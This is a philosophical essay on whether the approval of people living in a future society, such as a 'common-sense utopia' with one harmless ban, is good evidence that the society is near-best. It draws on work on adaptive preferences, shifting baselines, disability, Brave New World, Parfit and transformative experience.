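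Their extended version, the double reversal test, is harder for her to answer. Suppose a virus spreads through the utopia and slightly dulls everyone's capacity for joy. Doctors can't remove it, but they have a permanent treatment that raises the capacity by just enough to compensate, and everyone agrees to take it. Years later the virus starts to die out. If people do nothing, they will become more joyful than they were before the virus. It would be absurd for them to reinfect themselves to prevent this. If so, it seems they should also have welcomed the treatment if the virus had never come.

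Bostrom and Ord imagine this story repeating, with each poisoning ending in greater intelligence than before. After enough repetitions, the utopia's inhabitants might have little in common with us, even though there was no single step they should have resisted. Anyone who rejects this outcome has to say that the steps add up to a loss that no single step involves, which is not an unreasonable position.

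Cohen instead pointed to a passage in which Bostrom and Ord restrict their test to judgements about consequences, and said that he opposed assessing actions only by their consequences. Nebel doubts that this reply works. If we have reason to preserve valuable things, the world is plausibly better in one respect when we do, so conservatism is partly a view about consequences.

Nebel thinks conservatives have a better answer. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence can say that either would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. This explains why the current level is special without claiming it would be the best level to choose from scratch. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for the change may still be stronger.

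The online essay *Against Conservatism About Value* essentially objects that this answer builds the bias into a theory of value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a more modest basis for conservatism. We become attached to things, and severing those attachments is painful, which gives us a reason to favour things that someone is attached to. This is hard to dismiss as a bias, but it gives people today less say over the distant future, because nobody need feel that pain if the change to merging minds takes ten thousand years and each generation loses only what it no longer cares for.

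### Choosing from inside the machine

Surveys about a much older thought experiment give some idea of how much a person's starting point can affect this kind of choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that we care about more than how life feels from the inside.

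Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Among those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When the story gave no details of the real life, 46% chose to stay. Half chose to stay even when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

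If people preferred reality as such, we would expect far more of them to have chosen Monaco. De Brigard interprets the result as showing that many people prefer the life they have, whether or not it is real. This weakens the case for treating our reluctance to enter an alien future as a direct perception of its value, since people already living in that future might be just as reluctant to leave.

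In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove any influence of the status quo. In a version close to Nozick's, 84% of his participants refused the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which would be best for the stranger from now on. The machine was chosen by 55%.

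The drop from 84% refusing to 45% is large, but Weijers's second story differs from the first in more than one way. In the second, participants chose for somebody else, which might have made them care more about his happiness and less about his contact with reality. The surveys also can't separate bias from the kind of reason Cohen had in mind. A person who has spent her life in a machine has a history there, with friends she thought were real, and a conservative would expect her to want to keep that life.

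Participants in both surveys were making a choice about one person's life, not about the distant future. One option also involved deception, whereas the merging minds would live in the real world and know it. The results are good evidence that describing the starting point differently can change many people's answers, but they don't show how many people would choose common-sense utopia over a better alien future, or whether those people would be right.

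### Happy people who care about other things

Someone might also object to a future that keeps human bodies and human happiness but changes what people care about. Suppose the utopia's inhabitants gradually lose interest in wild nature, pave the forests, and are just as happy afterwards. An environmentalist today would still object, even if she believed they were happy, because she valued the forests for more than the contentment they brought people.

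Almost anybody in the past could have raised her objection against our world. A medieval monk who learned how many people now live without God might have thought our comfort irrelevant. If he was wrong to reject our world, we could be wrong to reject the one that succeeds it. A subjectivist can say that he and we are each right by our own standards, but then his rejection gives us no reason to regret having changed, and ours will give our descendants none.

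In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that changes in values are especially worrying now, because deep values drift with little to correct them. He compares cultures with species. For most of history there were many small cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those whose norms served them badly. Today most cultures have merged into a few very large ones, those pressures are weak, and norms change quickly. Hanson treats falling birth rates as a sign that deep values have drifted in a harmful direction.

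If Hanson is right, we can't assume that when later generations' values differ from ours, it is because they have learned something. That weakens one of the best reasons for deferring to them. But his standard is whether a culture can sustain itself, and a cruel culture might do that very well. His argument also applies to people today, whose values come from the same recent drift. The environmentalist can use it to question her descendants' indifference to forests, but it gives her little reason to trust her own love of them.

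People who want humanity to persist roughly as it is can still defend that wish without claiming that their values are reliable. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes bioconservatives as people who oppose enhancement because they want to conserve humanity as it is. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson recommends affirming and appreciating the given world, and connects this stance with Cohen. Cohen imagined a man steadily replacing his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". The opposite view is that a great future will almost certainly differ radically from the present, in its values and perhaps in the kinds of beings who live there, and that trying to preserve humanity would also preserve our mistakes.

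The disagreement is less clear-cut in practice. Human nature is unlikely to stay the same for a million years if left alone, so people who want to preserve it may have to intervene. Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's conservatism may support enhancements that preserve valuable human features. A conservative could favour a treatment that stopped people from slowly losing their capacity for love. And someone who welcomes change might accept whatever values people came to hold after long and open discussion, but reject the same values if they had spread by accident.

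How people feel about an open future also depends on where they expect it to lead. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), by Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton, reports six studies in which participants tended to expect future people to move towards their own views on politics, science, entertainment and consumer products. For example, supporters of President Trump expected his support to grow, while his opponents expected opposition to grow. The effect was larger than the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with us now. It appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people thought of their views as objective.

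The belief also influenced how participants bet money on politicians' future popularity, and in a field experiment with 660,542 people, it affected political donations.

These studies concern opinions that might change within a few years, so they should not be read as forecasts of the year 500,000. They suggest a problem with asking people today whether they would endorse a future whose values are left open. The environmentalist may say yes because she expects everyone to come to love forests, and a property developer may say yes because he expects everyone to stop caring about them, so at least one of them is endorsing a future that will not happen.

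## Whether people born into it would endorse it

Most people born into common-sense utopia would probably endorse it, including its ban. Their lives are excellent, their parents and teachers speak well of the constitution, and nobody they know has ever wanted the banned experience. But if they had grown up in a rather worse society, or a far better one, they might approve of it just as warmly.

### The fox and the grapes

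In the fable, a starving fox can't reach the ripe grapes at the top of a trellis and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. They must say the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so Elster says it is difficult to justify excluding him by appealing to his preferences.

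There is a case for the fox's response. La Fontaine, whose version of the fable opens Elster's chapter, ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. The Stoics trained themselves to want only what they could have, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would dismiss adapted preferences altogether. Elster distinguishes the fox from a person who deliberately works to change her own desires, which he calls character planning. Someone in the test case might read about the banned experience, see no prospect of trying it, and train herself to stop wanting it. Unlike the fox, who fooled himself about the grapes, she would know what she had done and why.

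Most of the utopia's inhabitants resemble neither of them. The fox wanted the grapes before he despised them, but these inhabitants never wanted the banned experience. Elster's term can still apply to them, because it covers preferences that people form under limited options as well as preferences that change. But they have no earlier desire that we could identify as what they really want. We would have to know whether they would still have no interest in the experience if it were available. The obvious way to find out is to lift the ban for a few decades, but nobody in the utopia wants to do that.

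The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about people who have much less than the fox and have learned to expect very little for themselves. Sen often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began, in which widows near Calcutta reported far less ill health than widowers, although women there were generally worse off. Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lived without reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Elster is concerned with rationalisation after the event, while Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with self-abnegation.

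LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says such cases are often given as a reason not to measure wellbeing by happiness. Sen and Nussbaum's alternative, the capability approach, looks at what people are able to do and be, and considers what they have reason to value as well as what they do value. This works well in Andhra Pradesh, where a doctor can discover malnutrition that a patient doesn't mention. It would help much less in common-sense utopia, because doctors and teachers would find everyone healthy and educated, and wouldn't think to check for an experience that nobody alive has had.

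### What could be wrong with an adapted preference

A boy discovers that he can't sing, takes up carpentry, and by thirty has no wish to sing. His preferences have adapted to his options, and nothing seems wrong with them. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner separates the good ones from the bad by asking how the person who has them would judge them. The carpenter would be glad to learn how he came to love his trade, so his preference is a good one by this test. Aesop's fox presumably wouldn't endorse his contempt for grapes, because he would be embarrassed to learn how he came to despise them.

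By this standard, the inhabitants' distaste for the banned experience might be respectable. If a historian tells a citizen that she dislikes it only because of her upbringing, the citizen can answer that her upbringing also taught her to dislike cruelty. She may examine the distaste carefully and be glad to have it. But she can pass the test more easily than the fox can, because he still knows what hunger is like, while she learned the standards she applies from the same people who taught her the distaste.

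Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) goes further, arguing that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. Dorsey takes no stand on whether they are problematic. Two women might both love walking in the mountains, one because she grew up far from the sea and learned to love what she had, the other because she grew up with both and liked the mountains better. It is hard to see why the first woman should get less out of her walks. And if a malnourished villager's contentment troubles us, the malnutrition seems to explain why, regardless of how she became content.

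If Dorsey is right, then to show that the ban harms the inhabitants, we have to show that the banned experience would have been good for them. Showing that the ban shaped their wants isn't enough. But his claim is about what makes a preference defective, and adaptation can still matter when we use preferences as evidence. If people who live near mountains come to prefer mountains and people who live by the sea come to prefer the sea, their preferences are a poor guide to which is better, even though neither preference is defective.

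Eftekhari, in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, answers Dorsey by identifying a fault that only some adaptive preferences have. People with the faulty ones change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. Suppose the founders of the utopia prized the freedom to do anything harmless. After the ban they still said they prized freedom, but now they meant the freedom to do anything harmless that was also decent. They reached a comfortable conclusion by changing what a word meant, which is an error in reasoning whatever one thinks of the ban. Their great-grandchildren learned the word with its new meaning, so they inherited the conclusion without making the error.

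On other accounts, the fault lies in people's circumstances. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defends a perfectionist account, which relies on a view of what a good human life contains. She thinks a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in circumstances that were bad for flourishing, and if she might be persuaded to give it up after scrutinising it and living in better circumstances. The villagers' acceptance of dirty water meets all three criteria. The inhabitants' acceptance of the ban fails the first, because their basic flourishing is about as secure as anyone's could be. Khader's account is meant to help people who work with the deprived, and it gives little reason to criticise a society whose only failing is that it could have been much more wonderful.

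Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places requirements on the options available to a person, not on the one she prefers. An aid worker can then object that a village has no school for girls without telling any woman there that her wish to stay at home is defective. On this view, we should assess the utopia's ban rather than its citizens' minds, which seems right. But the citizens have more options than anyone alive today, and it is not obvious that autonomy requires having the best option available.

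These judgements are hard even in ordinary life. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education. A teenager who says that university is not for people like him may be giving up something he would have loved, or he may just prefer repairing motorcycles. We could at least introduce him to some students, but the utopia's inhabitants have no one to meet who lives differently.

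### Plastic trees and missing fish

In the 1973 *Science* article *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?*, the planner Martin Krieger guessed that very little was wrong with them. He argued that people learn to value wild and rare places partly because of advertising and social prestige, so they could also learn to value artificial ones, which might give more people the feeling of being in nature. If he is right, a city could satisfy its residents either by looking after its forests or by putting up plastic ones and waiting for a generation that likes them.

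The environmentalist who objected to paving the forests will find this outrageous, but it is hard to say what the residents have lost if they are just as happy. A better complaint is that nobody preferred plastic trees when the city replaced the forests, so the residents' later preference can't have been the reason for replacing them. That preference can be a reason to leave the plastic trees up, which is a much weaker endorsement of the decision.

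Krieger imagined people learning to like a substitute, but people can also fail to notice that they have lost anything. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the way each generation takes the conditions of its youth as normal and measures decline from there. *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years.

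When asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, the old fishers listed five species for every one that the young fishers listed, and four fishing sites for every one. On their best ever day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common. The researchers found no evidence that the decline had been slower for the young fishers.

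Part of this gap is unsurprising, because someone who has fished for fifty years has had longer to watch species disappear and more days on which to make a record catch. Older fishers may also exaggerate. But other studies found a similar pattern. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* found that older fishers tended to report a greater relative decline since 1970. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status of large groupers* found that only fishers over 55 in Baja California perceived a drastic fall in grouper numbers.

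A Brazilian example is closer to the test case. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in the town of Arraial do Cabo, 73% of the older beach-seine fishermen recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. Some of today's main targets are fish that earlier fishermen ignored or used as bait. A young man there could be proud of a catch that his grandfather would have used as bait, and he would not be wrong to enjoy it.

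Young people don't always forget, however. Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Help Save Atlantic Goliath Grouper Researchers Turn to Local Fishers* (2025) quotes a 24-year-old Mexican fisher who had learned from others that goliath grouper, now rare in the local lagoon, used to be plentiful, and that people gathering oysters would put them in a sack. A civilisation that kept good records and took them seriously could resist shifting baselines for a long time. Records would help less in the test case, because a photograph of a huge fish is easy to understand, while a description of an experience unlike any other may mean very little to someone who hasn't had it.

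The fishers didn't endorse the depleted sea either. They underestimated how much had been lost, and the researchers suggest that this helps explain why society tolerates the loss. Such tolerance is closer to not noticing the loss than to endorsing it.

Baselines can also rise. The utopia's inhabitants have never known war or poverty, and may take peace and abundance for granted, as most people in rich countries do running water. With nothing worse to complain about, some of them might find one irrational ban intolerable. A few such people in each generation would be enough to keep the argument going for a million years. The assumption that nobody campaigns against the ban is probably the least realistic part of the test case.

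### When the outsiders are wrong

So far, the outsider has known something that the insider doesn't, but research on disability suggests that the reverse can easily be true. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a finding that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. The figure comes from a compilation by a campaigning group, Not Dead Yet, and "average or better" is a fairly low bar, but 86% is still far higher than many people would expect.

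The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks it is a serious mistake to discount these people's reports because they may have adapted their preferences, as the fox did. She argues that we can't treat disabled people's satisfaction as a distortion unless we already have good grounds for thinking that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. Without that requirement, any majority could dismiss the satisfaction of any minority whose lives it would not like to lead. A straight man who couldn't imagine being happy as a gay man, for example, might explain away every happy gay man he met.

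Sceptics can reply that people may change how they use a rating scale. Someone with a spinal injury might answer "good" because he is comparing himself with other people in his ward. This could account for some of the high ratings, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust the observers instead. They are guessing about a life they have never led, and are probably thinking mostly about what they could no longer do.

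People who assess a distant future are in much the same position as those observers. Someone today who shudders at the merging minds, or pities the residents who walk among plastic trees, is imagining the loss of what she has now. She does not have the residents' knowledge of what their lives are like.

Yet many disabled people have lived both with and without their disability. A man who lost the use of his legs at thirty is well placed to say whether his life is any worse. The inhabitants can tell us with equal authority that their lives are happy, but they have never lived without the ban, so they can't compare. We should therefore believe them when they say that their lives are good, but give much less weight to their opinion that nothing important is missing.

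### How much their approval tells us

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak that opinion might be as evidence. Suppose we know only that a rich and peaceful future has arrived, and we give it a 20% chance of being near-best. The chance that its inhabitants endorse it is 95% if it is near-best and 85% if it isn't, since they have still grown up in comfort.

We then learn that they endorse it. The probability that the future is near-best and they endorse it is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The probability that it isn't near-best and they endorse it is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. By Bayes' theorem, their near-unanimous approval raises the probability that it is near-best from 0.20 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.68), or about 0.22.

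If they reject it, the corresponding figures are 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12, so the new probability is 0.01 / 0.13, or about 0.08. Someone governing such a society should learn far more from its few serious critics than from its satisfied majority, because rejection is three times as likely when the future isn't near-best, whereas endorsement is only about 1.1 times as likely when it is.

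The result depends on how closely approval follows the quality of the future. In the table, the prior probability is always 0.20.

| Inhabitants | Chance they endorse it if near-best | Chance they endorse it if not | Probability near-best after endorsement | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know only their own society | 95% | 85% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Have tried what it bans | 95% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
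| Approve by design | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | Never happens |

The inhabitants' verdicts are far from independent because they went to similar schools and live under the same constitution, so a hundred billion endorsements are little better as evidence than one. Ten independent endorsements, each with the likelihoods in the first row, would raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.43. Ten societies that had developed separately and all endorsed their arrangements would be better evidence, provided that they had different bans.

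The same endorsement can be good evidence that life isn't miserable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that life in some future is miserable, and that people would endorse that future 10% of the time if it is miserable and 90% of the time if it isn't. Their endorsement lowers the probability of misery from 30% to about 5%. Except in a desired dystopia, asking people is therefore a fairly good way to find out whether their society is terrible, but their answers are poor evidence of whether a pleasant society is close to the best.

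### Approval that power has produced

Governments often claim the right to rule because their people accept them, so doubts about that acceptance are also doubts about the right to rule, not only about evidence. The philosopher Bernard Williams addressed this with his "critical theory principle", which appears in his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. Elster makes a similar point about the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but the fox may come to believe this without anyone teaching it to him, whereas Williams is concerned with beliefs that people hold because those in power instilled them.

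In Forethought's example, a dictator's subjects approve of him because someone designed them to, which clearly violates the principle. He can't cite their approval as a reason he should rule, because they would have approved however he ruled. The principle rules out that argument but doesn't show that he rules badly. He would have to defend his government in some other way, perhaps by pointing out that everyone is healthy and at peace.

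Williams's principle is harder to apply to common-sense utopia. The state enforces the ban and presumably runs schools that teach children that the banned experience is shameful, so state power helps produce their acceptance of the ban. But every state does something like this. Democracies teach children to value democracy, and if acceptance never counted when schools had encouraged it, no government has ever had acceptance that counts. Williams would need a way to distinguish teaching people to accept something from imposing that acceptance on them.

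One test is whether people would still accept the arrangement if they understood how they came to accept it. A child who learns at school that murder is wrong can later find out that the state wanted her to think so, and she will still think it because she can see other reasons. A serf who believes that God chose his lord might feel differently on learning that the lord's grandfather paid the priest to say so. It matters here that the lesson benefited the people who arranged it. In the utopia nobody profits from the ban, and the founders sincerely believed in it, so the inhabitants might learn its full history and still support it.

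Their acceptance would then meet Williams's test, but it would be almost no evidence about whether the ban is a good idea, because honest people can pass on a mistake as effectively as tyrants can spread a lie.

### People made to be content

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes. Technicians deprive embryos of the lowest castes of oxygen to lower their intelligence to suit the dull work they will do. Nurses give babies of the Delta caste electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers, and recordings tell sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their own caste. Almost all the adults are happy, and they have plenty of sex and entertainment, and a drug called soma for bad days.

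One of the state's Controllers defends the system by describing an experiment in which only the highest caste, the Alphas, lived on Cyprus. They quarrelled over who should do the menial work, most of them died in a civil war, and the survivors petitioned the Controllers to take over again. He presents this as a free choice in favour of the system. But the state had bred and trained those Alphas to give orders, so they unsurprisingly failed to live as equals, and Williams would not accept their petition as a justification for the system.

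The novel also reveals a weakness in accounts that look to what people would want under better conditions. Khader's third condition is that people might be persuaded to change their preferences. A lift operator whose brain never developed properly may be impossible to persuade. If we applied the condition literally, we couldn't criticize his contentment, precisely because the state had damaged him so badly. Khader could fairly answer that her account was never meant to cover people whose capacities someone had destroyed. We can condemn what the technicians did to the lift operator without judging his preferences.

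A man deprived of oxygen as an embryo has a straightforward complaint, although he can't understand it, because with enough oxygen he would have been cleverer and had a fuller life. A being designed from the beginning has no such alternative life to point to. Douglas Adams imagined a cow bred to want to be eaten, which recommends its own shoulder to diners. Moorhouse and MacAskill's contented digital workers are a more serious version of the same idea.

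Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to design people who love serving. Steve Petersen has argued that it can be permissible, because service would fulfil them as much as our own projects fulfil us, and nobody chose the source of their own desires either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that if an artificial being deserves the moral consideration that humans do, its designers should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. They think that designing such a being to be cheerful about its subordination is part of the wrong done to it.

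Petersen's comparison with ordinary people is fair up to a point, since genes and parents shape every child's desires. But parents have limited control over the result, and some children of devout families lose their faith. So when grown children approve of how they were brought up, their approval is slight evidence that they were brought up well. A designer who could guarantee approval could not use it to find out whether he had made a mistake.

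If the designed worker wonders whether her makers wronged her, they can reply that she would not have existed if they had designed her differently. This is a form of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a society that adopts a policy of using up its resources, which leaves later generations worse off. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries nobody alive would have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy seems to have been bad for none of them.

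The ban in the test case has presumably likewise changed who was born. After a few hundred years, no inhabitant can say she would have been better off if the founders had never passed it, because she would not have been born.

Parfit thought an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. This principle lets us criticise the founders without claiming that they made anyone worse off, but it does not yet cover cases where the numbers differ, as they do when a society stays small.

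Another answer is that a person can have a complaint against someone who didn't make her worse off. Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child only because a rich man has paid them to hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not otherwise have existed, but most people think the couple wronged the child. The designed worker could make the same complaint against her makers if they own her. It is less clear that she could if they had left her free and only made her easy to please.

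The inhabitants of common-sense utopia have a simpler reply. The non-identity problem can be used to defend the founders' decision to pass the ban, but not the present government's decision to keep it. Repealing the ban now would not undo the existence of anyone already alive, and by assumption it would make most of their lives far better. A citizen can be grateful for the ban because it led to her birth and still ask for its repeal. The designed worker may not be able to make a similar request, if her love of service is so central to her that removing it would make her a different person.

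## Whether people whose values change would endorse the result

A woman who lives through the transition to common-sense utopia may campaign against the ban at thirty and firmly support it at ninety. Her answer to whether she endorses the utopia may then depend on whether we ask her before or after her values change, so we need some way to decide how much each answer should count.

### The Russian and his wife

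In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

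Most of us think a person can release someone from a promise made to him. A general who orders his troops to attack at dawn, and to ignore any later order to the contrary, can still call off the attack. We make exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs a friend for the cigarettes he asked her to keep from him. But the middle-aged landowner is calm and sane, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks he is, in some sense, no longer the man she made the promise to.

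Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe this. In his view, a person's survival over time consists of physical connections and psychological ones, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and the psychological connections can be strong or weak. When they are very weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier self and a later self. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and suggests that the old man may no longer deserve punishment. He thinks commitments weaken in the same way.

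The young Russian in Parfit's story is easy to side with because his plan is generous. Suppose he had instead planned to evict the peasants, and had signed a document to stop himself from relenting. In middle age he relents and begs his wife to let the families stay. Few of us would want her to refuse, although she made the same promise and her husband has changed just as much. The story gives us a reason to think that a later self can't always cancel an earlier self's wishes, but not that the earlier self has better values.

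People about to enter the transition could bind themselves as the Russian did, by writing a constitution that forbids bans on harmless goods and giving a court the power to enforce it against their own later wishes. If nearly all of them ask for such a ban sixty years later, the judges will have to decide, like the wife, whether to honor the people's earlier wishes or their current ones.

Doctors can sometimes resolve a conflict of this kind by asking which self is competent to decide. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease, whose doctors treated him by stimulating areas deep in his brain with electrodes. After three years the stimulation made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. His behaviour became chaotic, he had delusions of grandeur, and he ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted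 the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. They couldn't relieve both the mania and the severe disability, so they let him choose between them while he was unstimulated and competent. He chose the stimulation, which meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) return to the case when they discuss how brain stimulation can affect a patient's identity. It seems right that the patient made the decision while competent, since he could not weigh the options while manic. But he need not have approved of anything he valued while manic, because he may have accepted the mania only so that he could move. Someone could likewise agree to a change in her values to gain peace or a much longer life, and still think the new values worse.

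The doctors' rule doesn't help with the woman who changed her mind about the ban, because she would pass any test of competence both at thirty and at ninety.

### What the earlier self can't know

The younger woman may also be unable to judge the life she is rejecting. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach a person what something is like, which she could learn only by having the experience, and they change her core preferences and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* contrasts becoming a parent, which does both, with tasting durian, a tropical fruit. Tasting durian teaches a person what it is like and how much she values it, but probably won't change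 what she wants from life.

This makes it hard to choose rationally in the usual way, by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Paul thinks a childless woman can't put a value on what being a parent would be like for her, even if she knows the statistics about parenthood, because she can only learn what it's like by becoming one. And if she somehow learned how she would value it afterwards, she would still have to decide whether to use her future preferences or her present ones.

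Paul suggests that someone whose values would change could choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. People could enter a transition for the same reason, but endorsing the discovery would not mean they had endorsed whatever future it led to.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015) denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine in advance. She adds that even if it were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what parents tell her. She also discusses the worry that parents are glad their children exist and may mistake this for evidence that having children was a good decision. The first people through a transition would have no one to ask. Those who came later could ask the first, and should probably believe them about whether they are in pain or lonely. They should be more careful about believing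 that the new values are better, since the people telling them so now hold those values.

People may also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of thirty-year-olds with the recollections of forty-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over fifty.

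In another of the studies, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time. People ten years older would pay only $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had relied on people's memories. Ideally, they would have asked people for predictions and then measured the same people ten years later. If forty-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, thirty-year-olds' predictions could be right.

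Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their results on personality with a separate survey that had measured 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement between the two times, where 1 means no change, the American adults scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that people remembered the amount of change quite accurately and underestimated future change. However, the two samples answered different questionnaires, and Quoidbach and colleagues had recruited theirs through the website of a popular television show. They also made no such comparison for values, which matter most here.

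SciTechDaily mentions another doubt, that people may be reluctant to predict the unknowable. If people have no idea whether they will become more or less religious, "about the same" is a sensible guess, but as a group they would then seem to predict too little change. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking 1,163 people only how much they would "change as a person", not in what way, and still found the gap.

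People probably underestimate how much they will change, although it is uncertain by how much they do so for their values. A person who happily agrees to leave her future values open may be assuming that she will still hold roughly her present opinions when she is older.

### Weighing one self against another

If neither self should decide alone, we could let both count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts from his own long uncertainty about whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes treating himself as a kind of collective of past, present and future selves with different values. On his view, the best option is the one with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities, which are numbers representing how much each self values that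 option.

Suppose a woman can keep her present values or let them change. Keeping them scores 10 for both her present self and her later self. Changing them scores 4 for her present self, who dislikes the idea, and 18 for her later self, who will love the result. If the present self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, keeping scores 10 and changing scores 4w + 18(1 − w), which is 18 − 14w. Changing scores higher only if w is less than 4/7. With equal weights, changing scores 11 and keeping scores 10.

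The result depends on how many selves she counts. If she adds a past self who agreed with her present self, and weighs all three equally, the average score for changing is (4 + 4 + 18)/3, or about 8.7, and she should stay as she is. But if she instead expects to live another thousand years and counts a separate self for each decade, a hundred later selves each score the change at 18. The average is then about 17.9, and her present self's score barely affects it. People who could live indefinitely would therefore have to accept nearly any change that their later selves would like enough, however much their present selves hated the idea.

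One way to avoid this, borrowed from Parfit, is to give a later self less weight if she is only weakly connected to the present one. In the example with two selves, changing is the better choice only if the later self counts for more than three quarters as much as the present self. If such a big change of values leaves her only half as connected to her later self as to her present one, the present self gets 2/3 of the weight and she should keep her values. This seems sensible, but it makes the method more conservative the bigger the change is, even when the change is a great improvement.

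The method also requires that we can compare utilities across selves, so that 18 for the later self measures more of the same thing than 10 for the present self. In standard decision theory, the unit of utility is arbitrary, like the size of a degree of temperature. We could halve all the later self's numbers without misdescribing any of her preferences. Keeping would then score 5 for her and changing would score 9, so with equal weights, keeping would now win by 7.5 to 6.5. Only the unit has changed, so the method gives no answer unless something fixes the right unit.

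Denying that losses can ever be compared between people leads to strange conclusions. Parfit mentions the view that if I lose my finger and you lose your life, it makes no sense to say that your loss may be greater than mine. Hardly anyone believes this about a real case. It should also be easier to compare two selves of one person than two strangers, because the later self can remember how much her old values mattered to her.

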